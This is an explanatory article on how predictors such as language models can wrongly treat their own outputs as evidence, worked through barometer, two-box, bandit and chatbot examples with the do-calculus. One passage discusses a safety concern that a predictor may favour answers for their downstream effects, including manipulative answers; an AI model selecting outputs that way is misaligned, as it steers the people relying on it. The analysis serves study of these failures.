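# When a predictor treats its own output as evidence rather than intervention

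## What it means to condition on an output or to intervene with it

A predictor is a learned model that gives probabilities for the missing or next part of a sequence, such as the next word of a text, the next move in a game or tonight's entry in a weather log. Large language models are the best-known example. Engineers train a predictor on sequences that other people or processes produced, and then often use it to produce part of a sequence. The predictor's output is the part it adds, which may be a word, an action or a published forecast.

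This change of use creates a statistical problem. Each item in the training data carried information about the circumstances that led someone to write it. A doctor who wrote "prescribed penicillin" had probably examined the patient and found an infection. A predictor can write the same words because they are a likely continuation, without anyone having examined a patient. If it then assigns a higher probability to an infection, it has used its own output as evidence about a fact that had no influence on that output. In causal inference terms, the predictor has conditioned on its output when it should have treated the output as an intervention.

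### A barometer and a storm

Low air pressure makes a barometer's needle fall, and it also brings storms. The needle has no effect on the weather. Philosophers use this example to show how two events can occur together without either causing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* credits it to Jeffrey (1969).

Suppose that the pressure is low on 20% of days. The needle falls on 90% of low-pressure days and on 10% of the rest. Storms come in the same proportions, and once the pressure is fixed the needle and the storm are independent of each other. (The figures come from an example of the same shape, about bananas and migraines, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018).) Over 1,000 days this gives:

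| Pressure | Needle | Weather | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | falls | storm | 162 |
| low | falls | no storm | 18 |
| low | steady | storm | 18 |
| low | steady | no storm | 2 |
| normal | falls | storm | 8 |
| normal | falls | no storm | 72 |
| normal | steady | storm | 72 |
| normal | steady | no storm | 648 |

Dividing the last column by 1,000 turns the table into a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of values the variables can take.

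Conditioning means updating every belief after observing that a variable took a certain value. An onlooker who sees the needle fall can discard the days on which it stayed steady. A storm occurred on 170 of the remaining 260 days, so P(storm | needle falls) is about 0.65, compared with 0.26 over all days. The storm is more likely because seeing the needle fall raises the probability of low pressure from 0.20 to 0.69.

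Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, which removes the influence of its usual causes. Suppose someone pushes the needle down with a finger on each of the 1,000 days. The pressure is still low on 200 of them. Storms come on 180 of those days and on 80 of the other 800, so there are again 260 days with storms. In computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, P(storm | do(needle falls)) = 0.26.

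A directed causal graph records which variables influence which, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The graph for this case is needle ← pressure → storm. It also gives a way to split the joint distribution into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes:

P(pressure, needle, storm) = P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

Intervening on the needle deletes the middle factor, leaves the other two as they were, and fixes the needle at its new value. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, give the general rule under the name of truncated factorisation. On the graph, it amounts to cutting the arrow that points into the needle. Written out, with the sums running over low and normal pressure, the two calculations are:

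P(storm | needle) = Σ P(storm | pressure) × P(pressure | needle)

P(storm | do(needle)) = Σ P(storm | pressure) × P(pressure)

They differ only in the last factor. The onlooker gives low pressure a weight of 0.69, while the person with the finger keeps it at 0.20, having learned nothing about the air.

The table alone does not determine the graph. The same 1,000 days also fit a world in which the needle drives the pressure and the pressure drives the storm. In that world, pushing the needle down would raise the chance of a storm to 65%. Kaddour and colleagues give a similar example with a lawn sprinkler. They reverse the arrows of a sensible graph and get one in which a slippery pavement leads to rain, although both graphs imply the same conditional independences. A predictor can therefore match its training data perfectly and still lack the information needed to determine what an intervention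 does.

If we delete the pressure column, a learner using the other two columns will still find, correctly, that storms follow 65% of falling needles. Pressure is now a hidden cause, a variable that influenced the data but that the learner cannot see. Statisticians also call it a latent variable, or a confounder when it influences both variables under study.

Moving the barometer needle by hand is an intervention only if the experimenter sets it independently of the pressure, for instance by consulting a randomising device. If the experimenter checks the pressure first and pushes the needle down only when the pressure is low, storms accompany the lowered needle 90% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this variant against theories that define causation through free action, because the experimenter acts freely, yet the needle and storms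 remain correlated.

### How an output gets into the evidence

A language model writes by repeating one step. The network takes the prompt and the tokens generated so far (a token is a word or a piece of one) and computes a probability for every possible next token, as *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes. A sampler draws one token according to those probabilities. The program appends it to the context, and the network runs again on the longer text. This procedure relies on the chain rule of probability, by which any joint distribution over a sequence is a product of next-item predictions:

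P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The next prediction conditions on the appended token just as it does on every other token in the context. Chat systems insert markers that show whose turn it is, and a model can learn to use them, but it is still conditioning on the tokens in its context.

Suppose a predictor is trained on a log in which each line records the movement of a barometer needle and then the evening's weather, but not the air pressure itself. When an operator asks for a new line, the predictor has a 26% chance of writing "needle fell", after which it gives a storm a probability of 65%. If it writes the opposite, it gives a storm 12%. This imitates the log perfectly, because the chain rule guarantees that generated lines occur in the same proportions as real ones. But these probabilities are wrong if someone reads them as a forecast for this evening, or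 if the real weather supplies the next entry. The predictor chose its words about the needle without access to the air pressure, so the chance of a storm tonight is 26% whichever words it wrote.

It might seem that the predictor should simply ignore what it wrote. A thought experiment from Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, shows why this is not enough. A statistician fits a model with unknown parameters θ to a data set D and then draws simulated data S′ from the fitted model. She would never feed S′ back in as though it were fresh data, because it only reflects what the model already contained. But now the source that produced D takes S′ as an input and returns new data D′ that depend on it. She cannot interpret D′ without knowing S′. The correct update is

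P(θ | D, do(S′), D′) ∝ P(D′ | D, S′, θ) × P(D | θ) × P(θ)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The simulated data remain in the formula as the circumstances under which D′ arose. Ordinary conditioning would multiply in one more factor, P(S′ | D, θ), and so reward whichever parameters made the statistician's own simulation look likely. An agent may learn from the effects of its actions, then, but the fact that it took them tells it nothing about θ.

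*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) applies the same reasoning to a language model in conversation. A user supplies the first and third words of a text, and the model supplies the second. Let θ be what human writers knew or intended that the model cannot see. For the fourth word, the model should use P(x₄ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃), which excludes the evidence x₂ would have given about θ if a person had written it. A model with ordinary training instead computes P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃), which includes that evidence. The two probabilities are nearly equal when the user's words make θ clear, but they can differ greatly when those words are ambiguous and the model cannot find out more.

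### Two backward updates, and feedback

A backward update is a change in belief about something that comes causally before the variable that prompted the change. Most backward updates are sound, such as inferring low pressure from a needle that fell by itself or diagnosing a disease from its symptoms. Predictors that produce output are prone to two unsound kinds.

Self-delusion, also called auto-suggestive delusion, occurs when a predictor infers supposed hidden causes from its own output, even though it chose that output without knowing them. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give an everyday example in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*: a language model has to say who wrote a research paper, is unsure, and guesses "Maxwell" at random. Its context now includes a sentence naming Maxwell as the author. In the training data, people who wrote such sentences mostly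 had some way of knowing, so the model may go on to repeat and elaborate the guess. The model's error is treating the guess as evidence of who wrote the paper, rather than guessing in the first place, since it had to give some name.

The update from consequences happens before the output exists. Suppose a predictor has to fill in the blank in "Tonight's forecast: ___", and on the evidence of the past week it gives "storm" 60%. It also gives 5% to the harbour closing tomorrow. Then it learns that the harbour master closes the harbour whenever the log forecasts a storm. The two probabilities are now inconsistent, because the closure must be at least as likely as the entry that triggers it. The predictor can fix this by raising the closure to 60% or more, or by cutting "storm" to 5% or less. Raising the closure is correct, because the evidence from the past week hasn't changed. A predictor that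 cuts "storm" instead has let the expected effects of an output change how likely that output seems.

The second repair is sometimes right. If the 5% had rested on better grounds than the 60%, the clash would have been a fair reason to doubt the storm. In the harbour example, the 5% was low only because the calculation left out the harbour master. A system that has a rough estimate of what is plausible, but no record of how it reached that estimate, may be unable to tell these situations apart.

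The two errors need separate fixes. Marking every past output as an intervention prevents self-delusion, but the predictor can still weigh candidate outputs by what would follow them. This second error, the update from consequences, is more worrying for safety because a predictor that shifts probability away from answers with unusual consequences is, to that extent, selecting answers for their effects, even if nobody gave it a goal.

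A third matter is feedback from a forecast to its outcome, which involves no mistaken inference. If skippers read a forecast in the log that many boats will get into trouble tonight, they stay in port and few get into trouble. This influence is real and runs forward in time. A predictor free of both errors still has to account for it, and may have to look for a fixed point, a forecast that is still correct once its own effect is counted. Feedback can also help a forecast come true. A 2026 essay, *a case for llms as self predictors*, builds a theory of agency on this and defines actions as a subset of the beliefs that become more likely to be true when the predictor holds them.

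### Where the ideas come from

Between 2008 and 2010, Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun worked out the statistics of data an agent produces itself. Their 2008 paper, *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, describes an adaptive agent as a mixture of modes of operation, each suited to a different possible world. Their 2009 paper identifies the flaw in the obvious Bayesian design as updating the mixture's weights after every symbol, including the agent's own actions. Under their alternative, the Bayesian control rule, only observations change the weights. They show that such an agent settles on the right mode under certain conditions, including that hypotheses no observation can distinguish must recommend the same behaviour.

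The update from consequences has a different origin. In 2019 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked whether a model trained only to fill in blanks might start giving manipulative answers, such as naming a solar-cell material because doing so would lead to articles that were easy to predict. A commenter objected that a coherent probability distribution would not behave this way. Byrnes agreed and narrowed his worry to systems that estimate plausibility by rules of thumb. He later called the error "retrocausal".

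In a 2021 report, Ortega and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, applied the earlier analysis to large sequence models. They opened with an imaginary fast-food chatbot that keeps insisting on cheeseburgers, and reduced the problem to a choice between two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. According to Douglas and colleagues, Zhang and co-authors had described the same problem in 2020 for imitation learning, in which a machine learns to act by copying demonstrations.

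### The order of checks on a real system

Someone who has to judge a particular predictor can begin with questions that need no mathematics.

1. Take a typical sequence and mark who supplied each item. If the predictor never reads anything it wrote, self-delusion cannot arise.
2. For each item the predictor supplies, ask what the people or processes behind the training data knew when they supplied such items. If the context gives the predictor the same information, conditioning and intervening lead to the same answer.
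3. Check whether the predictor had some access to the hidden cause after all, as the experimenter did who looked at the pressure before touching the needle. Its output may then be real evidence, and discounting it would throw information away.
4. If a cause does remain hidden, draw the graph and look for a back-door path, a non-causal connection between output and outcome that enters the output through one of its causes. Needle ← pressure → storm is such a path. See whether any visible variable blocks it.
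5. Find out how the system selects its outputs, and in particular whether it compares long continuations. Then change what would follow an output while keeping everything before it the same. Its probability should not move.
6. Ask who acts on the output. If the outcome depends on what they do, look for a forecast that would survive its own publication.
7. Measure the errors on the finished model before choosing a remedy, because later training may already have reduced them. Douglas and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions eliminates auto-suggestive delusions.

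## Calculating the error when a model imitates an expert

Self-delusion is easiest to calculate when a predictor copies an expert who knows something the predictor cannot observe. Ortega and colleagues calculate it for the prize-or-frog problem, in which one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The predictor learns from a long record of which box the expert opened and what was inside. The record leaves out the prize's location, θ, so θ is a hidden cause of the expert's choice.

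### Two boxes

Write a for the box opened. Three mechanisms generate the record:

- P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = 1/2
- P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise
- P(prize | θ, a) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise

As long as the expert plays and the predictor watches, all goes well. The predictor gives each box probability 1/2, sees the expert open box 1, and correctly expects a prize:

P(prize | a = 1) = Σ P(prize | θ, a = 1) × P(θ | a = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

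Now the predictor plays. It samples a box from its own probabilities and happens to draw box 1. If it conditions on that choice, it again expects a prize with certainty, and it would have been just as certain after drawing box 2. But the location of the prize had no influence on the draw, so θ keeps its original probabilities:

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a = 1) × P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

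The error shrinks when the expert is less reliable. If the expert finds the prize only 80% of the time, the conditioning predictor assigns probability 0.8 to finding the prize, because it in effect applies the expert's success rate to its own guesses. The correct probability is still 1/2.

As with the barometer, the answer depends on a causal order that the record does not show. If a host waited for the player to pick a box and then put the prize in it, picking box 1 would cause the prize to be there, and certainty about its location would be correct.

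Douglas and colleagues make the same point with a stock trader who knows whether a share is about to rise or fall. Every record of this trader ends in profit, whether the trader bought or sold. A predictor trained on these records without the trader's private information buys or sells at random and predicts a profit either way. More records of the same kind or a larger model would not help, because the predictor already fits the records perfectly and none of them shows an uninformed trader.

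### The factor that an intervention drops

Once the box is open, the predictor also learns its contents, o. Its posterior, meaning its updated probabilities for θ, depends on how it treats the choice of box:

| Treatment of the choice | Posterior over the hidden cause |
|---|---|
| Conditioning | P(θ \| a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a \| θ) × P(o \| θ, a) |
| Intervening | P(θ \| do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o \| θ, a) |

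The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen a if θ were true. It belongs in the formula when the expert made the choice. A predictor that chose without seeing θ was equally likely to choose a under every hypothesis, so the factor cancels. The last factor still includes the choice a, because the contents of a box give no information about θ unless one knows which box it was.

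Suppose the predictor opens box 1 and finds the frog. Intervening gives "prize in box 1" a weight of 1/2 × 0 and "prize in box 2" a weight of 1/2 × 1, so the prize must be in box 2. Conditioning gives them weights of 1/2 × 1 × 0 and 1/2 × 0 × 1. Both are zero because the predictor had assigned this event zero probability, so the posterior is undefined. A neural network would still output some probabilities here, but its training doesn't determine them, since the expert never found the frog.

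### Five arms

A bandit problem offers a player several slot-machine arms to pull, each with its own chance of a reward. Ortega and colleagues use five arms, and θ is the number of the best one. The best arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows θ but pulls the best arm with probability only 0.6, and each other arm with probability 0.1. The predictor has learned these probabilities and must play without knowing θ.

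Say it pulls arm 3 first and gets no reward.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Expert pulls arm 3 | Arm 3 pays nothing | Weight, conditioning | Weight, intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 is best | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.030 | 0.05 |
| Another given arm is best | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.015 | 0.15 |

The second row applies to each of the other four arms. Conditioning therefore gives arm 3 a probability of 0.030 / (0.030 + 4 × 0.015) = 1/3 of being the best, and intervening gives it 0.05 / (0.05 + 4 × 0.15) = 1/13. Both started from 1/5, so the conditioning predictor raised its probability that arm 3 is the best after a failure on that arm.

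In terms of odds, the pull multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and the missing reward divides them by 0.75/0.25 = 3. Under conditioning each failure therefore doubles the odds. Under intervening it cuts them to a third. If the predictor pulls only arm 3 and never gets a reward, the probability that arm 3 is best develops like this:

| Failures in a row | Conditioning | Intervening |
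|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.077 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.000004 |

A real run is less tidy, because the predictor copies the expert's carelessness and strays to other arms, and each of those pulls counts in favour of the arm it lands on. This is not enough to rescue it. Suppose it is almost sure of arm 3 while arm 1 is really the best. It then pulls arm 3 in 60% of rounds and arm 1 in 10%. Averaged over these pulls and their rewards, the logarithm of the odds of arm 3 against arm 1 changes in each round by

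- conditioning: 0.5 × ln 6 − 0.35 × ln 3 ≈ +0.51
- intervening: −0.35 × ln 3 ≈ −0.38

The rewards are evidence against arm 3 in both cases. When the predictor conditions on its own pulls, those pulls outweigh the rewards, and its mistaken confidence grows. A predictor stuck on a wrong arm earns a reward in 30% of rounds, compared with 35% for picking arms at random and 55% for the expert.

Ortega and colleagues sampled three runs of twenty rounds for each method. The best arm is arm 1 throughout.

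| Method | Arms pulled | Pulls of arm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 34333 33333 33333 33333 | 0 |
| Conditioning | 21212 11111 11111 11111 | 17 |
| Conditioning | 55222 25241 22222 22225 | 1 |
| Intervening | 14431 11531 11411 11111 | 14 |
| Intervening | 54534 53323 11155 11111 | 8 |
| Intervening | 21115 45414 51111 14111 | 12 |

The run shown at the top stayed on arm 3 after the second round, even though it earned only five rewards. The second conditioning run did best of the six because it tried arm 1 early and stuck to it. Conditioning makes a predictor keep choosing the same arm, which is harmless when that arm happens to be a good one. Six runs can illustrate this behaviour but are too few to measure how often it occurs.

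Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran the same bandit for 2,000 rounds, with 100 trials at each setting of the expert's error rate and the noise in the feedback. Their two learners differed only in whether the posterior included the factor for the expert's choices. The learner that left the factor out matched the expert at every setting where the feedback carried any information. The one that included it matched the expert at some settings but failed at others, and a slight change in the error rate or the noise could make it fail. When it failed, it repeated the arm it had picked at random in the first round, so it was right in about one episode in five.

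In this family of bandits, a confident mistake reinforces itself when the expert's choice shifts the odds by a larger factor than a reward does. Here the factors are 6 and 3. If the best arm gave a reward 90% of the time and the others 10%, a reward would shift the odds by a factor of 9, and the mistake would fade. The border between these two outcomes is sharp because a small change in the numbers near it reverses the direction in which the odds drift, and over 2,000 rounds even a slow drift determines the outcome.

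These learners were formulas, and a trained network might have learned to play differently. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, tested this by training a recurrent network, which carries a memory from round to round, to predict the expert's pulls. They generated new expert data for every update so that the network could not memorise a small data set. Over ten training runs, its choices closely followed the conditioning formula, both when it watched the expert and when it played for itself. Ordinary training had taught it the right formula for watching, but it kept using that formula when it played, and so did much worse than the expert.

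### The sequential rule and Thompson sampling

For a longer interaction, the correct rule is the Bayesian control rule of Ortega and Braun, under which only observations change the beliefs. With a hidden cause that stays fixed, the probability of the next action is

P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ) = Σ P(aₜ₊₁ | θ, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ) × P(θ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ)

and the posterior on the right follows from the previous one:

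P(θ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ) ∝ P(oₜ | θ, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ) × P(θ | do(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁), o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

After the failure on arm 3, for example, the intervening predictor pulls arm 3 again with probability 0.6 × 1/13 + 0.1 × 12/13 ≈ 0.14, and the conditioning predictor with probability 0.27.

An easier way to carry out the sum is to draw one value of θ at random from the current posterior, then do what the expert would do if that value were true. In the bandit, this means drawing an arm, supposing that it is the best, and copying the careless expert who believes so. This gives every action exactly the probability in the formula, provided each round uses a new draw.

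Statisticians know this as Thompson sampling. *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) recounts that Thompson proposed it in 1933 for drug trials. If the evidence so far gives one of two drugs a probability P of being better, a proportion P of the next patients should receive it. This limits how many patients receive the worse drug without abandoning a drug that has only done poorly by chance. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) explains that a greedy method instead settles on a single estimate of θ and optimises for that.

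Strict Thompson sampling takes the best action for the sampled θ. A looser version, which Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) call Bayesian imitation in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, copies the expert's behaviour for the sampled θ. The two coincide in the prize-or-frog problem because the expert is perfect, but they differ in the bandit. Removing the delusion makes the predictor only as good as its expert, so an imitator that has identified the best arm still pulls it only 60% of the time. It collects rewards in 55% of rounds, where strict Thompson sampling would approach 75%.

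The rule also doesn't guarantee that the agent will find θ quickly. Vuorio and colleagues point out that the fastest way may require deliberate exploration, which an expert who already knows θ never demonstrates. Ortega and Braun add that two hypotheses may predict the same observations under the agent's current behaviour. The agent then can't tell them apart until it has behaved differently for long enough, and it doesn't know in advance how long that is.

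*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that, for a countable class of possible environments, the expected performance of strict Thompson sampling approaches the optimum in the long run. Proving that the average loss per step also goes to zero requires assuming recoverability, roughly that no early mistake does permanent damage. The bandit satisfies this assumption because a bad pull doesn't change the machine.

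*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) shows that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, effectively learns to imitate Thompson sampling if its training target is always the best action for the task at hand, even if the actions in its context come from a much worse player. But Chen and colleagues tested transformers trained in a similar way on three kinds of bandit and found that they didn't behave exactly like posterior samplers. A network that samples from a posterior should give the same answer if its past rounds are reordered, and its present action probabilities should equal the average of its future ones over continuations it generates itself. The networks consistently failed the reordering test, and the variants able to generate continuations also failed the averaging test, even when their decisions were nearly as good as Thompson sampling's.

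Passing these tests would not have ruled out self-delusion. In the prize-or-frog problem, the conditioning predictor becomes certain of box 1 half the time and of box 2 the other half, so its average probability for each box is still 1/2, as the averaging test requires. A deluded predictor can update consistently by Bayes' rule and still be wrong about who made the choice.

### The same formula for words

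In a conversation, the predictor's actions are the words it writes, and its observations are the words of the user. In the four-word example from the previous section, where the predictor wrote only x₂, the two posteriors over the writers' hidden knowledge θ are:

P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

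The lower line omits the likelihood of x₂, the word that the predictor wrote itself.

Invented numbers for Ortega and colleagues' imagined fast-food chatbot show how much this can matter. Suppose a restaurant serves either tacos or cheeseburgers, with equal probability, and a customer asks what is on the menu. In the training data, staff who answered this question were right 95% of the time. The chatbot hasn't seen the menu and writes "cheeseburgers". The customer replies that it's tacos. Customers contradict wrong answers 80% of the time and right answers 20% of the time.

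If the chatbot conditions on its own answer, the odds of cheeseburgers are 0.95/0.05 × 0.20/0.80 = 4.75, a probability of 83%. If it treated the answer as an intervention, only the customer's reply would count, and the probability would be 20%. Only the customer has provided any information, but conditioning gives the chatbot's guess more weight than the customer's reply.

A language model does not calculate θ in this way. Nobody tells it what θ is or which values θ can take, and its training only adjusts the probability of the next word given the earlier ones. The formulas describe how a perfect predictor of human text would treat its own words if it could not tell them apart from human ones. Experiments are needed to find out how closely actual models match this. Ortega and colleagues also warn of a slower version of this error, in which generated text enters later training data and reinforces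 the model's earlier guesses.

### When the error is small

The two posteriors agree whenever P(a | θ) doesn't change the result, as when the boxes are glass or the customer pastes in the whole menu. Ortega and colleagues expect the posteriors to nearly agree in many practical tasks, because the observations contain enough information to identify the task. The error also disappears if the experts' choices never depended on θ, because P(a | θ) is then the same for every hypothesis.

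Between these extremes, the error depends on how much the observations reveal compared with the expert's choices. Vuorio and colleagues varied the reliability of both in the five-armed bandit, from perfect to pure noise. The conditioning predictor performed as well as the expert only where the expert's choices were noisier than the rewards. Blind copying therefore works worst when the expert is skilled and the environment is unpredictable. More rounds don't necessarily reduce the error, because each one adds another of the predictor's own actions along with another observation.

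An imitator may repeat itself because of self-delusion or because it has too little data, and the two are easy to confuse. In one simulated task, a running robot has to reach a target speed that the expert can see, while the imitator only learns whether it is too fast or too slow. Swamy and colleagues found that giving the imitator a memory of the last five steps made it worse, which they attributed to it treating its own past actions as the expert's. Vuorio and colleagues tried the task with a reliable speed signal and saw no such harm. Plain imitation did as well as a method that could consult the expert during training, and fell clearly behind only when they randomised the speed signal 20% of the time. They suspect that the earlier imitator had too little data to handle situations the expert never got into. One way to tell the two causes apart is to make the observations more reliable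 while keeping the amount of data fixed.

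## Using the do-calculus to test whether conditioning is safe

The calculations so far needed every probability in the model, including how often the expert opens each box for each prize location. An inspector of a real predictor rarely has those numbers, but may well know what the people who produced the training data could see. That knowledge is often enough to tell whether conditioning on an output gives the same answer as intervening with it. To check, the inspector draws a causal graph and applies the do-calculus, three rules that Judea Pearl introduced in 1995 for rewriting expressions that contain do(·).

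### Reading independence off a graph

A path is any chain of arrows joining two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Whether information passes along it depends on the variables in between and on which of them are observed.

| Pattern | Example | Middle variable unobserved | Middle variable observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| chain | pressure → needle → log entry | open | blocked |
| fork | needle ← pressure → storm | open | blocked |
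| collider | coin → bell ← prize | blocked | open |

The following example illustrates the collider row. Someone who has no information about which of two boxes holds a prize tosses a coin to decide which one to open. An assistant who can see both the coin and the prize rings a bell if the coin has picked the right box. The coin and the prize are independent, but anyone who hears the bell can work out from the coin where the prize is. Observing an effect of the bell, such as a neighbour's complaint about it, would also open the path between the coin and the prize.

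*Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) combines these patterns into one definition. A set of observed variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider where neither the collider nor any of its effects is in the set. If the set blocks every path between x and y, it d-separates them, and x and y are independent given the set in every distribution that fits the graph.

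Back-door paths enter an output through one of its causes. If we delete all arrows that leave the output, only these paths remain, so we can use d-separation in the trimmed graph to check whether the observed variables block them all.

### The three rules

Let x be the output under test, y the outcome, z the information available to the predictor, and s any variables already set by intervention, such as earlier outputs. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) lists the rules below, rewritten here with these letters. Each holds if s and z together d-separate x from y after the deletions in the last column.

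| Rule | Equation | Arrows to delete first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P(y \| do(s), x, z) = P(y \| do(s), z) | into s |
| 2 | P(y \| do(s), do(x), z) = P(y \| do(s), x, z) | into s and out of x |
| 3 | P(y \| do(s), do(x), z) = P(y \| do(s), z) | into s and into x |

Rule 1 drops an observation that is irrelevant to y. Rule 2 replaces an intervention with an observation. Rule 3 drops an intervention that makes no difference, but the arrows into x have to stay if x influences anything in z.

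With no earlier interventions, Rule 2 is the test for self-delusion:

P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | x, z) if z d-separates x from y once the arrows out of x are gone

A predictor that passes the test can treat its own output as if the expert had written it. If it fails, the two probabilities might still be equal because of the particular numbers, but the graph doesn't guarantee it.

Rule 3 shows that an output cannot change beliefs about things it doesn't cause. In the two-box problem, the prize's location influences the expert's choice, and both influence the contents of the opened box. Intervening on the choice removes the arrow into it, so the only path left between choice and location is choice → contents ← location. The collider at contents blocks that path, so P(location | do(choice)) = P(location).

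Once the box is open, its contents are part of z. The choice influences those contents, so the proviso applies. We can no longer use Rule 3 to drop the choice, because we still need the choice to interpret what was in the box.

The same rule covers text that an operator writes on the predictor's behalf. Some systems get a predictor to play well by starting the record with the desired result. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing the goal is itself an action, and conditioning on it gives false information about the hidden cause. Suppose half the machines in a casino pay out in 90% of games and the other half in 10%. In the records, 90% of wins came from generous machines, so a predictor prompted with "result: win" continues as though there were a 90% chance that it was playing a generous one. The machine it will actually play still has a 50% chance of being stingy.

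### The two boxes with different information

In the original problem, the expert knew where the prize was, but the model didn't have that information. The result of the test depends on what information is available to each of them.

Suppose first that the model also sees the prize's location. After we delete the arrow from choice to contents, the only remaining path between them is choice ← location → contents. Observing the location blocks this path, so Rule 2 applies and conditioning is safe.

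Now suppose the expert and the model both see only a clue, such as a scratch on one of the lids, that points to the box with the prize 90% of the time. The expert usually opens the box it points to and sometimes opens the other for reasons unrelated to the prize. The path is choice ← clue ← location → contents. The clue is in the middle of a chain and the model has observed it, so conditioning is again safe. Both calculations give a 0.9 chance of a prize in the box the clue points to and 0.1 in the other.

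In the last case, the expert sees the location and the model is given only the clue. The path is again choice ← location → contents, and the clue is a side branch that doesn't block it, so the test fails. For example, in 1,000 rounds where the clue points to box 1, the prize is in box 1 in 900 rounds and in box 2 in the other 100. The expert opens the right box every time, so all 900 records of opening box 1 and all 100 records of opening box 2 end with a prize. A model that conditions on its choice therefore wrongly assigns probability 1 to a prize, whichever box it opens.

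The correct answer takes all three rules. Write c for the clue, a for the choice, o for the contents and θ for the location. Ordinary probability gives

P(o | do(a), c) = Σ P(o | do(a), θ, c) × P(θ | do(a), c)

where the sum runs over the two locations. In the first factor, Rule 1 drops the clue, which adds nothing once the location is known, and Rule 2 replaces do(a) with a. In the second factor, Rule 3 drops do(a). This leaves

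P(o | do(a), c) = Σ P(o | θ, a) × P(θ | c)

The chance of a prize is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9 for the box the clue points to, and 0.1 for the other.

Giving the model more information doesn't always help. Suppose the record in the coin-tosser example places the bell before the choice. The path is choice ← coin → bell ← location → contents. If the model's input omits the bell, conditioning is safe because the collider blocks the path, and the model correctly gives a prize a 50% probability. If the input includes the bell, conditioning on it opens the path. Every ring in the training data preceded a prize, so after a ring the model predicts a prize with certainty, although a box it picks itself still has only a 50% chance of containing one. The coin-tosser knew nothing about the prize, so checking only what the expert knew would miss this case.

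### The graph behind the data and the graph in use

The graphs above describe how the training data came about, but a different graph applies once the predictor writes the output itself. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) considers two ways to represent the sampler that picks each token. The idealised version treats the pick as truly random, while the literal version includes the pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program whose results only look random. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a related construction, in which each token is a fixed function of the prompt, the model and a random noise term.

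All these versions lead to the same graph for present purposes:

context → output ← random draw

The network's weights also influence the output, but they stay the same from round to round. The location of tonight's prize can reach the output only through the context. Since the predictor has the context in front of it, no back-door path is open, and conditioning on the output would be harmless if the predictor's probabilities described this graph. But they describe the graph behind the training data, in which an arrow ran from the location to the choice. As long as nothing else has changed, the two are related by

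P(y | x, z) in use = P(y | do(x), z) in the training graph

where z includes the whole context. The predictor has learned P(y | x, z) in the training graph, so that is the graph on which to run the Rule 2 test.

People who study language models can make a similar mistake when they interpret an output. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses a guessing game in which a model claims to have a secret word in mind, answers questions about it and finally names it. The word may have come from the last random draw, and the request to reveal it has changed the context. The paper uses "deferred commitment" for the error of taking such a report as evidence that the model had settled on the word earlier.

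### Sampled outputs as stochastic interventions

Strictly, do(x) sets a variable to one fixed value, as when someone moves a barometer needle by hand. A predictor draws its output from a distribution that depends on the context. *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2019) gives rules for this case, called the σ-calculus. Its example of a stochastic intervention is a policy that cuts smoking among people under 21 by 90%, which no single do(x) describes because some of them still smoke.

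The σ-calculus has three rules that mirror Pearl's and reduce to them when every intervention sets a fixed value. One difference is that a policy change must pass the d-separation check in both the graph before the change and the graph after it. Setting a variable to a constant only removes arrows, but a new policy may add arrows by responding to variables the old one ignored.

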